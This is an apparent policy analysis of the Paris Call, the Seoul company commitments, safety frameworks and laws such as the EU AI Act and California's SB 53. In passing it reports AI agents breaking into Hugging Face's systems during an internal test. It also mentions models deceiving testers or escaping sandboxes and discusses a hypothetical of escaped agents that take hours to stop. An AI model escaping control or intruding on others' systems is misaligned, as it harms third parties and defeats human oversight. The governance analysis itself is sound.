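Developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down their models' operations. The promise covers training and internal use as well as released products. This matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a rule covering only released products would not have applied to them.

The promise covers only operations "within their control". When a customer uses a model through a company's own servers, the company can cut off access. It can also stop an agent acting on somebody else's network, as long as the model behind the agent runs on the company's machines. It can't stop a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen and is running elsewhere. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs release some model weights for anyone to download, so for those models the promise covers only the copies the companies run themselves.

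Developers also promised to have a mechanism but did not commit to using it. They have not agreed, for example, to shut down a model that deceives its testers or escapes its sandbox. The examples in the text include "restrictions" and "pauses" as well as shutdowns, so a developer could respond to a serious incident by limiting what a model may do and leaving it running. A working off switch is still worth having, and an inspector could test one, though the Call does not provide for inspectors.

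Developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards from open models, including by abliteration, a technique that alters a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They want to address this risk while keeping the benefits of open models for research and innovation, but they do not promise to take any action. Chinese companies were also missing, though they have the most reason to discuss the problem because they release most of their models openly.

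Companies make slightly firmer promises about their own management. They are "committed to working on" a clear structure with independent oversight and enough resources, though they could still be working on it in five years without breaking that promise. They also recognise the importance of monitoring models for new abilities and protecting researchers who report problems.

#### Incidents, whistleblowers and liability

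The Security Council's briefers had agreed more on incident reporting than on any other subject, and Macron made it one of his three priorities. The Call's language on it is surprisingly weak. The signatories describe rapid alert systems as "essential", but only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing information in time, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

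OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems again, the Call would not oblige OpenAI to warn Hugging Face, tell the French government or publish an account within any set period, though other laws or contracts might. The passage usefully covers "precursor signals" of serious harm as well as completed incidents. Under any reporting system that followed this wording, a laboratory that saw a model trying to escape and stopped it would have something to report.

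Governments made a firmer commitment on whistleblowers, promising secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Because the duty falls on states, it could help people whose employers never signed. A British channel, for instance, would be open to staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It would be less useful to an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco, because Britain could receive the report but could not stop an American employer from dismissing the engineer under American law.

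Governments also recognise that laws need to settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. If an American company's model shut down a Canadian hospital, the hospital would need to know whom it could sue and where. The signatories do not suggest an answer. They present clearer liability partly as a benefit to companies, which would gain "legal certainty for their economic development".

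### Compared with Seoul

In Seoul, laboratories and governments signed separate texts. In Paris they signed the same document, so each can remind the other of what it promised. Governments can't fairly demand more openness from OpenAI, for example, if they have not opened the whistleblower channels they promised.

The shutdown mechanism, the common format for findings and the whistleblower channels are new. The companies' Seoul promises also did not cover liability or the removal of safeguards from open models. Interest in incidents dates back at least to the 2024 statement of intent, which in the UK government's text listed monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents" among the things institutes could do together.

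The Call's main omission is a counterpart to the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that a company cannot keep below its own risk thresholds. The signatories praise the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork, so the five companies that signed both texts have not withdrawn their earlier promise. But Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia did not sign in Seoul, and the Call does not commit them to halt development or deployment at any level of risk.

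The Paris Call also omits the ministers' plan for shared thresholds, which the UK government had called the first agreement of its kind, although several governments signed both texts.

The Call also sets no deadlines, unlike the Seoul commitments, whose deadline led several companies to publish their safety frameworks just in time.

### The argument over limits

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the Call lacks teeth. The article points to the absence of shared risk limits. CeSIA had made the underlying argument before the meeting in *Attachez vos ceintures*, which compares AI with aviation, where strict requirements force manufacturers to design with extreme care and crashes are very rare despite tens of thousands of flights a day. It also points out that nobody can sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without certification by an outside body,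 whereas AI developers assess themselves against levels of acceptable risk that they have chosen.

The comparison with a pressure cooker is slightly inexact. Engineers know how pressure cookers fail and can test for it, but evaluators have no equally reliable test for whether a model will deceive its users or help with a weapon. The point about who decides still holds, because even an imperfect test is more trustworthy when the company that wants to sell the product does not also set the pass mark.

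The Call addresses at most half of this complaint. It gives outside evaluators a larger role than they had in Seoul, though with many qualifiers, and it sets no pass mark. Suppose the signatories build their repository and it shows one model completing 60% of a set of tasks related to biological weapons, while another completes 20%. Everyone could see which was more capable, but no signatory would have agreed that 60% was too high. The company behind the first model could release it the next day without breaking any promise in the Call.

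CeSIA favours an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspection missions to member states. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* argues that such an agency could establish common red lines and check that developers respect them. It expects voluntary principles to be abandoned, evaded or ignored. The article also cites 145 university professors in Germany who called for binding safety rules.

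Macron argued for the Call on the grounds that AI's risks should be anticipated and managed as the technology is developed, and that safety depended on joint action by the people who build AI and those who govern it, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The signatories similarly say in the declaration that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

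Supporters could add a better argument, that limits are of little use until testers agree on how to measure a model. On this view, a common method and published results come first, and thresholds can follow. That order is reasonable, but the signatories did not promise to set thresholds, and the last governments to plan shared ones let the plan lapse.

The weak wording is also hard to defend as a way to win wide support, because Google, Meta, the United States and China still did not join. The companies that signed had asked for more. The declaration omits the rule about evidence of safety that Altman had proposed to the Security Council, as well as the verification and narrow bans that Amodei had wanted.

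Bengio's position suggests that people can support the Call, a modest text, without thinking it sufficient. He had sharply criticised the companies in New York and asked for licences, yet LawZero is on the first list of signatories, along with SaferAI, which also works on AI risk.

### The next dates

The signatories did not create a secretariat, set a date for another meeting or arrange a review of their promises. Nobody has been assigned to write the common framework, build the repository or decide whether a mechanism for incidents would help. The Network could write the framework, because the signatories "recognize the role" it can play in making methods and results easier to compare, but it would have to persuade the six members that did not sign.

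The most obvious occasion to report progress is the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government set out its broad plans in August 2026, three months before the Call (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026). Switzerland has not signed the Call, so it has no duty to put the Call on the agenda. But many of the same companies will probably attend, since the usage findings they promised in New Delhi are due by then. The signatories could publish their first results in the common format there.

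After the Paris meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027 (Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026)). It will hold the presidency that year, when Andy Burnham hopes to broker a global agreement. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and South Korea, so it could fill the largest gaps in the list of signatories. Of the states that signed in Paris, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan are members. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain will need the consent of an American government that has rejected global governance of AI before it can publish any standards in the group's name.

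## Whether companies have kept their forum commitments

The Seoul commitments are the only company promises from the forums that outsiders have had time to check. The usage findings promised in New Delhi are not due until June 2027, and the Paris Call contains no deadlines. Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published the frontier safety framework they promised, and at least five of those twelve have since weakened theirs.

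### Who published a framework

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve frameworks that March. xAI's was still a draft, and the company released a final version in August. The table follows the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Home country | Published a framework | Published something narrower | No framework |
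|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| China | – | – | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | – | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | – | – |
| France | – | – | Mistral AI |

IBM summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers only AI that runs on a user's own device.

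The total does not seem to have changed since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the same six companies as having no framework. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, but only three of the nine from other countries did. Some of the companies that did not publish one have a partial excuse. 01.AI and MiniMax joined three days before the deadline, and a company well behind the frontier could argue that most of the commitments did not apply to its models.

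Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Its failure to do so is harder to excuse because the summit was in its own capital. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to give the AI Office a safety framework, so it may have given the regulator one that it hasn't made public.

Zhipu's chief executive signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The corporate leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not sign. In December 2025, Zhipu was working on a plan for risks to human survival, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Six months later, it had still not published a safety framework.

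### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that had very little substance, so Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

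Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers accept that AI companies have had far less time to develop these practices than airlines or nuclear operators. But they calculated that a company copying the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

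The companies did best at describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They did much worse on having anyone check those decisions. Seven did not mention internal audits. Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. The median score on measures against loss of control was 6%.

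Under the Seoul text, outsiders should be able to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. The companies that published frameworks have mostly fallen short on this promise as well. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying what would count as either. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that thresholds were rarely quantitative.

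G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for caution about that result. But other companies outside the leading group also did well on particular points. Naver, for example, leaves final decisions to its board or a risk committee. Companies whose models are far from any dangerous threshold can promise more because they are less likely to have to act on their promises.

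The study cannot show whether companies keep their written commitments. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Grok 4's hacking ability also exceeded the thresholds in xAI's February draft framework. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. The draft was the only framework xAI had published by the Seoul deadline, though the company could argue that a draft is not binding.

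### How companies score on conduct

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies had done about eight commitments from 2023. These were made to the US government rather than at an international forum, but ten of the sixteen companies that made them also signed the Seoul commitments.

The researchers broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. Two of the researchers answered every question for every company, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, largely because the promises were vague, and resolved these disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

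The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for this promise as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Some of these scores are misleading. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. A company with excellent security would score zero for it if it kept the details secret, even though it had never promised to publish them.

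The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more recent. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, the treatment of whistleblowers and military use of AI. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

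The table compares the results for Seoul signatories that appear in at least two of the three studies.

| Company | White House promises kept, end of 2024 | Content of safety framework | Safety grade, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
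| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |

The columns use different standards, so OpenAI's fall from 83% to 33% does not mean its conduct became worse. Wang and colleagues gave full credit for fairly modest steps, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies with nuclear operators. The rankings are more informative than the scores, and all three studies put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two.

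That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three studies rely mainly on what companies publish. A company that writes long reports will do well in each of them, whether or not its models are safer. The Future of Life Institute also sent companies a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered, but it could not verify their answers. Two of the institute's indicators are questionable measures of safety: whether a company answered the questionnaire, and whether it endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a position on policy.

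Small changes in the index's grades mean little. OpenAI's grade dropped from a C+ to a C between December 2025 and July 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. The drop in xAI's score from 1.17 to 0.65 is large enough to take seriously, though xAI had also stopped answering the questionnaire.

In their own answers, Anthropic and Meta described their safety frameworks as substantially implemented, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still putting theirs into practice two years after Seoul. OpenAI also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. A few months later, Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for fast and accurate incident reporting.

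### Which models the institutes tested before release

At Bletchley, several companies agreed to let the British institute test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, published six months later. No government publishes a full list of the models its institute has tested, but the Future of Life Institute collected what was known about the testing of one leading model from each of the nine companies it covered.

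| Model | Government testers named | Private testers named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | UK AISI | – |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | UK AISI, CAISI | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | – | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | – | – |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | None | None |
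| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | – | – |
| V4 (DeepSeek) | – | – |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | – | – |

Zhipu said it had not commissioned any outside testing. A dash means only that the index lists no tester. Both institutes keep some findings private, and CAISI has run far more evaluations than this table shows. Google DeepMind has agreements with both institutes, so one of them may have tested Gemini 3.1 Pro without appearing in the index. There is public evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, have continued to give the British institute early access.

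That access can be extensive. UK AISI examined an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.7 for signs of misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend) and could read the model's full written reasoning. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished details of how its monitoring works. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking capabilities.

Government testers also often have more financial independence from AI companies than private testers do. OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers, though some decline, and Google DeepMind pays outside testers for their time. Both companies say that payment does not depend on the results. OpenAI reported no financial ties to CAISI or UK AISI beyond giving them free use of its models. But OpenAI still decides what its own published report includes about their findings, and testers need its approval to publish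 results from pre-release testing.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave outside testers little time before release, with the longest continuous access lasting between two and three weeks. OpenAI's staff also began using the model widely before outside tests had finished, while Meta completed its outside tests before wide internal use. The order matters because a model can do damage before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

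Accusations that companies gave outside testers access too late are hard to check because Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not disclose when outside testing took place in their release schedules. The best-documented dispute, over Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, is poor evidence that companies broke their commitments, because the White House had asked for American testing to come first.

### How companies have weakened their promises

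Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight revisions since then, five of them from version 3.0 in February 2026 onward. In version 3.0 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors are doing.

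Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful company stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would take the lead, which could make the world less safe. Stelling and colleagues also report an argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. Staff have a reason not to find a danger if finding one means the company must stop work.

The change was less abrupt than it looked, because the previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached the same level of capability without equivalent protections. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

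Critics reply that every laboratory could use this reasoning. If each one will stop only when the others do, none has to stop first. One reviewer for the index judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the same panel, accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so" (Future of Life Institute).

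Anthropic had presented its commitment to pause as a limit on its own conduct, and the commitment is much weaker if it applies only when competitors accept the same limit. Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would not have stopped the race, but the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model above a company's own risk threshold has no exception for competition.

Other leading signatories have also weakened their commitments. According to the index, OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, Google DeepMind has in effect abandoned its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has also retreated from its own. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

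The revisions also made some promises vaguer, as Stelling and colleagues found when they compared successive versions of two frameworks.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: when AI speeds up AI research too much | For example, twice the rate of 2020–2024 | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
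| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to testing by outside teams | xAI "may" give outside teams unredacted documents |
| xAI: telling law enforcement about a serious incident | "Immediately" | "We may notify" |

Google DeepMind's new version was weaker in some respects but not all. It covered harmful manipulation and added more on models that act against their developers' intentions. But unlike the previous version, it allowed the company to justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

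Under the Seoul text, a company may change its approach if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic followed this procedure, explaining its changes at length, but gave up much of the substance of its promise. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI, so these two companies appear to have fallen short on procedure as well as substance.

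In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. Each wanted companies in several countries, including China, to stop together under terms others could verify. None offered to stop first or defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it. David Krueger, another of the index's reviewers, welcomed these gestures but thought the chief executives were still not telling the public how urgent the danger was.

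### Did the forums make a difference?

Companies may have written frameworks because governments asked them to in Seoul, or they may have promised only what they already intended to do. The explanation seems to differ between the leading laboratories and other companies.

METR recorded in August 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before they signed in Seoul. Anthropic's appeared two months before the Bletchley summit. The Seoul summit cannot have caused any of the three, though it may have led Google DeepMind to publish sooner, as its framework came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened.

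The other nine frameworks came after the Seoul summit. At least six of them, counting xAI's draft, appeared in the month of the deadline, so the deadline very likely affected when those companies published. Some of these companies, such as Cohere and G42, whose models were well behind the best, may have written a framework only because they had promised to.

Later events support this. The list stopped growing after the deadline, and no company that missed it is known to have published a full framework since.

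Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments and have not published a framework, while most signatories have. But the companies most willing to sign were probably also the most willing to write a framework. Nationality also complicates the comparison, because the three Chinese companies that signed have not published frameworks either. Signing therefore seems to have made no difference among Chinese developers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did not sign but published a framework for frontier risks with Concordia AI in 2025.

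The White House promises show a similar pattern. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before Wang and colleagues scored them, so the head start explains little of the gap. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the promises better. They could not tell what any company would have done without the promises. They recommended that future promises require companies to report what they changed as a result.

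Publishing a document is easy, so a better test of a promise is whether a company keeps it when doing so is hard. The evidence on this is less favourable to the forums. The leading laboratories weakened their pause commitments as their models became more capable and those commitments became more likely to matter. Some have nevertheless held models back. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but two months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause regardless of its competitors, so that promise did not cause the restriction.

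New laws will make it harder to tell how much the forums influence companies. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. If Mistral now published the framework it promised in Seoul, European law would be a more likely reason than the Seoul commitment, which it has ignored for more than a year.

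## What can make a forum commitment enforceable

An enforceable commitment needs a clear description of what would break it, someone outside the company who can check, and a penalty. The forum texts provide little of this. Mistral, for example, has more reason to obey European law than to keep its Seoul commitment, because the European Commission can fine it for breaking the law. Legislators, courts, customers and other companies can add the missing elements, and each has already done so in at least one field.

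### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI since August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must test them, reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns them into detailed procedures.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company that follows it writes a safety framework, as under the Seoul text, but must also give it to the AI Office. The framework has to cover cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the Seoul text, the chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents,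 such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. Eight of them had signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Of the nine companies that the Government of the Netherlands lists as signatories of the Paris Call, all except Hugging Face and Synthesia also signed the whole code.

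xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused the whole code as too restrictive and said that it set Europe "down the wrong path". No Chinese developer is on the list.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, as well as a simpler way to prove that they obey the EU AI Act. Meta, which did not sign the code, must find its own way to prove compliance, and xAI, which signed only part of it, must do so for transparency and copyright.

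The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The complaint is partly fair, since companies that decline to sign must still obey the law behind it. That legal obligation also makes the code stronger than the Seoul commitments.

### What the AI Office can do, and has done

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines and order a company to correct a problem (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also have a model taken off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

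The European Commission can evaluate models without the company's consent, whereas British and American testing depends on it. Under the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. This can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and more if necessary. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

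Before appointing an outside expert to run an evaluation, the Commission must look at the expert's ties to AI companies, including any contracts in the previous twelve months. If the risk of serious harm is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding, before it opens formal proceedings. Otherwise the process is slower, and a company facing a fine, for example, has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

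The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Companies are legally required to answer. If one does not, the Commission can send another request and then fine it (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

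The break-in at Hugging Face and the similar incidents at Anthropic were the office's first hard case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November, it had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These requests were still several steps short of an order or a fine.

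These incidents happened during testing, and lawyers and Apollo Research disagree about whether the Act covers internal tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, and lawyers told reporters that the incidents therefore fall outside the Act. Apollo Research, which studies deception and loss of control in AI, argues that the exemption ends when a company starts using a system internally, or when people in the EU use its output. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the existing rules adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

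Apollo's argument has some support in the Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to address systemic risks from development as well as use. But one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, largely excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes. The AI Office therefore has a reasonable case when the model is already on the European market, but a much weaker one when the model has never been released outside the laboratory.

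### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to turning the Seoul promises into law. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

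The companies must also follow their published frameworks. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that substantially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The Seoul text included the same request, but with no deadline or penalty.

Under California's law, companies largely decide what their frameworks contain. In February 2026, Anthropic could still drop its promise to pause development unilaterally, because the law does not set a risk level at which development must stop. The law may also discourage specific promises, since a company that makes fewer of them is less likely to break one. The fines are also small for companies this large. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the European maximum would be $300 million.

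New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design but gives companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, instead of California's usual 15 days. The state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Without them, California's attorney general would learn of most violations from the company, the press or a whistleblower.

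California protects whistleblowers who work on these risks. For example, an OpenAI safety engineer in San Francisco can report a serious danger to the state attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, Israel, Norway, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. A signatory becomes a party only when it ratifies. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

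The convention has limited reach over AI companies. Its rules on human rights, democracy and the rule of law apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must "address" the risks but can choose between applying the convention's rules and taking other measures, so a government could cite an existing law and change little.

Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research is mostly exempt too, except for tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception could cover a test in which agents might break into a hospital's computers.

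Parties to the convention report to one another on what they have done and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. No international inspectors visit laboratories. The convention's main value for frontier AI is that a party's duty to address the risks continues after an election unless the new government formally withdraws.

### Courts and contracts

Regulators can sometimes enforce a voluntary promise without a new law, by treating a false promise as deception. Google had said that it followed the Safe Harbor principles, voluntary rules for handling Europeans' personal data that the United States and the EU had agreed on. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of breaking those principles when it launched a social network called Buzz. Google settled and accepted 20 years of independent privacy audits. A year later it paid $22.5 million after the commission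 accused it of violating the settlement.

AI companies' forum promises could become enforceable if the companies repeat them to customers. Under European consumer law, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it claims to follow, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. Most of the Paris Call would fail this test. A promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" is neither firm nor easy to verify.

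Contracts can make commitments more precise. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, clothing brands and trade unions signed a legally binding accord on factory safety. The accord provided for independent inspections and allowed the unions to take brands to arbitration. The unions brought cases against two brands and settled both, one for $2.3 million. AI laboratories could sign a similar accord with governments, large customers or insurers. But the clothing brands signed after a disaster and under heavy public pressure, and laboratories have little reason to volunteer for arbitration.

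A buyer can also write a forum commitment into an ordinary contract. A health service that licenses a model could require the supplier to prove each year that it can switch the model off, and could cancel the contract if it can't. This protects the buyer, but the public learns little because commercial contracts are usually confidential.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. In a negligence case, a company's published promise can help show what a careful developer would have done. New EU rules on defective products, which national laws must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, so an injured person will not have to prove the developer was careless. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

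### Agreements between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lets rival laboratories exchange safety information. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in models and safeguards, and capabilities of concern. If one company finds a way around its model's safeguards, the others can check whether it works on theirs before regulators learn of it.

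When companies agree to tell each other about incidents, the main sanction for a company that withholds its own is that the others will probably share less with it. Customers and governments outside the group cannot enforce the agreement.

Competition law limits what else companies can agree to. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to delay releasing models is riskier because it restricts what rivals sell. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had used legitimate technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.

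AI laboratories could agree on a weak safety standard that none would exceed. Regulators therefore have good reason to watch them, even when a joint pause might be in the public interest. The safest solution is for a government to order the pause or expressly permit it.

### The shutdown promise, route by route

In the Paris Call, developers promised to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", even during internal use. Suppose a signatory's agents escape during an internal test and enter another organisation's computers. The agents still run on the signatory's own machines, but its engineers need nine hours to stop them all because they have to find and end each process separately.

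| Route | Who could check | What would count as a breach | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call alone | Nobody has the task | Having no working mechanism | Criticism |
| EU code and AI Act | AI Office | Failing to control systemic risk; the slow shutdown would be evidence | An order, withdrawal from the market, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general, with help from whistleblowers | Breaking a shutdown promise in the company's own framework, or misleading the public about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
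| Council of Europe convention | Other parties, mainly through governments' reports | A government's failure to address the risk | Discussion and negotiation between governments |
| Contract | The customer, or an inspector it appoints | Missing the agreed shutdown time | Compensation, cancellation or arbitration |
| Consumer law | A consumer regulator or court | Telling customers about a mechanism that does not work | Orders, audits and, in some cases, fines |
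| Agreement between laboratories | Other members, if the company lets them | Breaking whatever rule they had agreed | Loss of cooperation |

It is unclear whether taking nine hours to stop the agents would break the Call. The company eventually stopped them, and the signatories did not agree on a maximum time or say whether one control must reach every copy. A law or contract would have to specify both.

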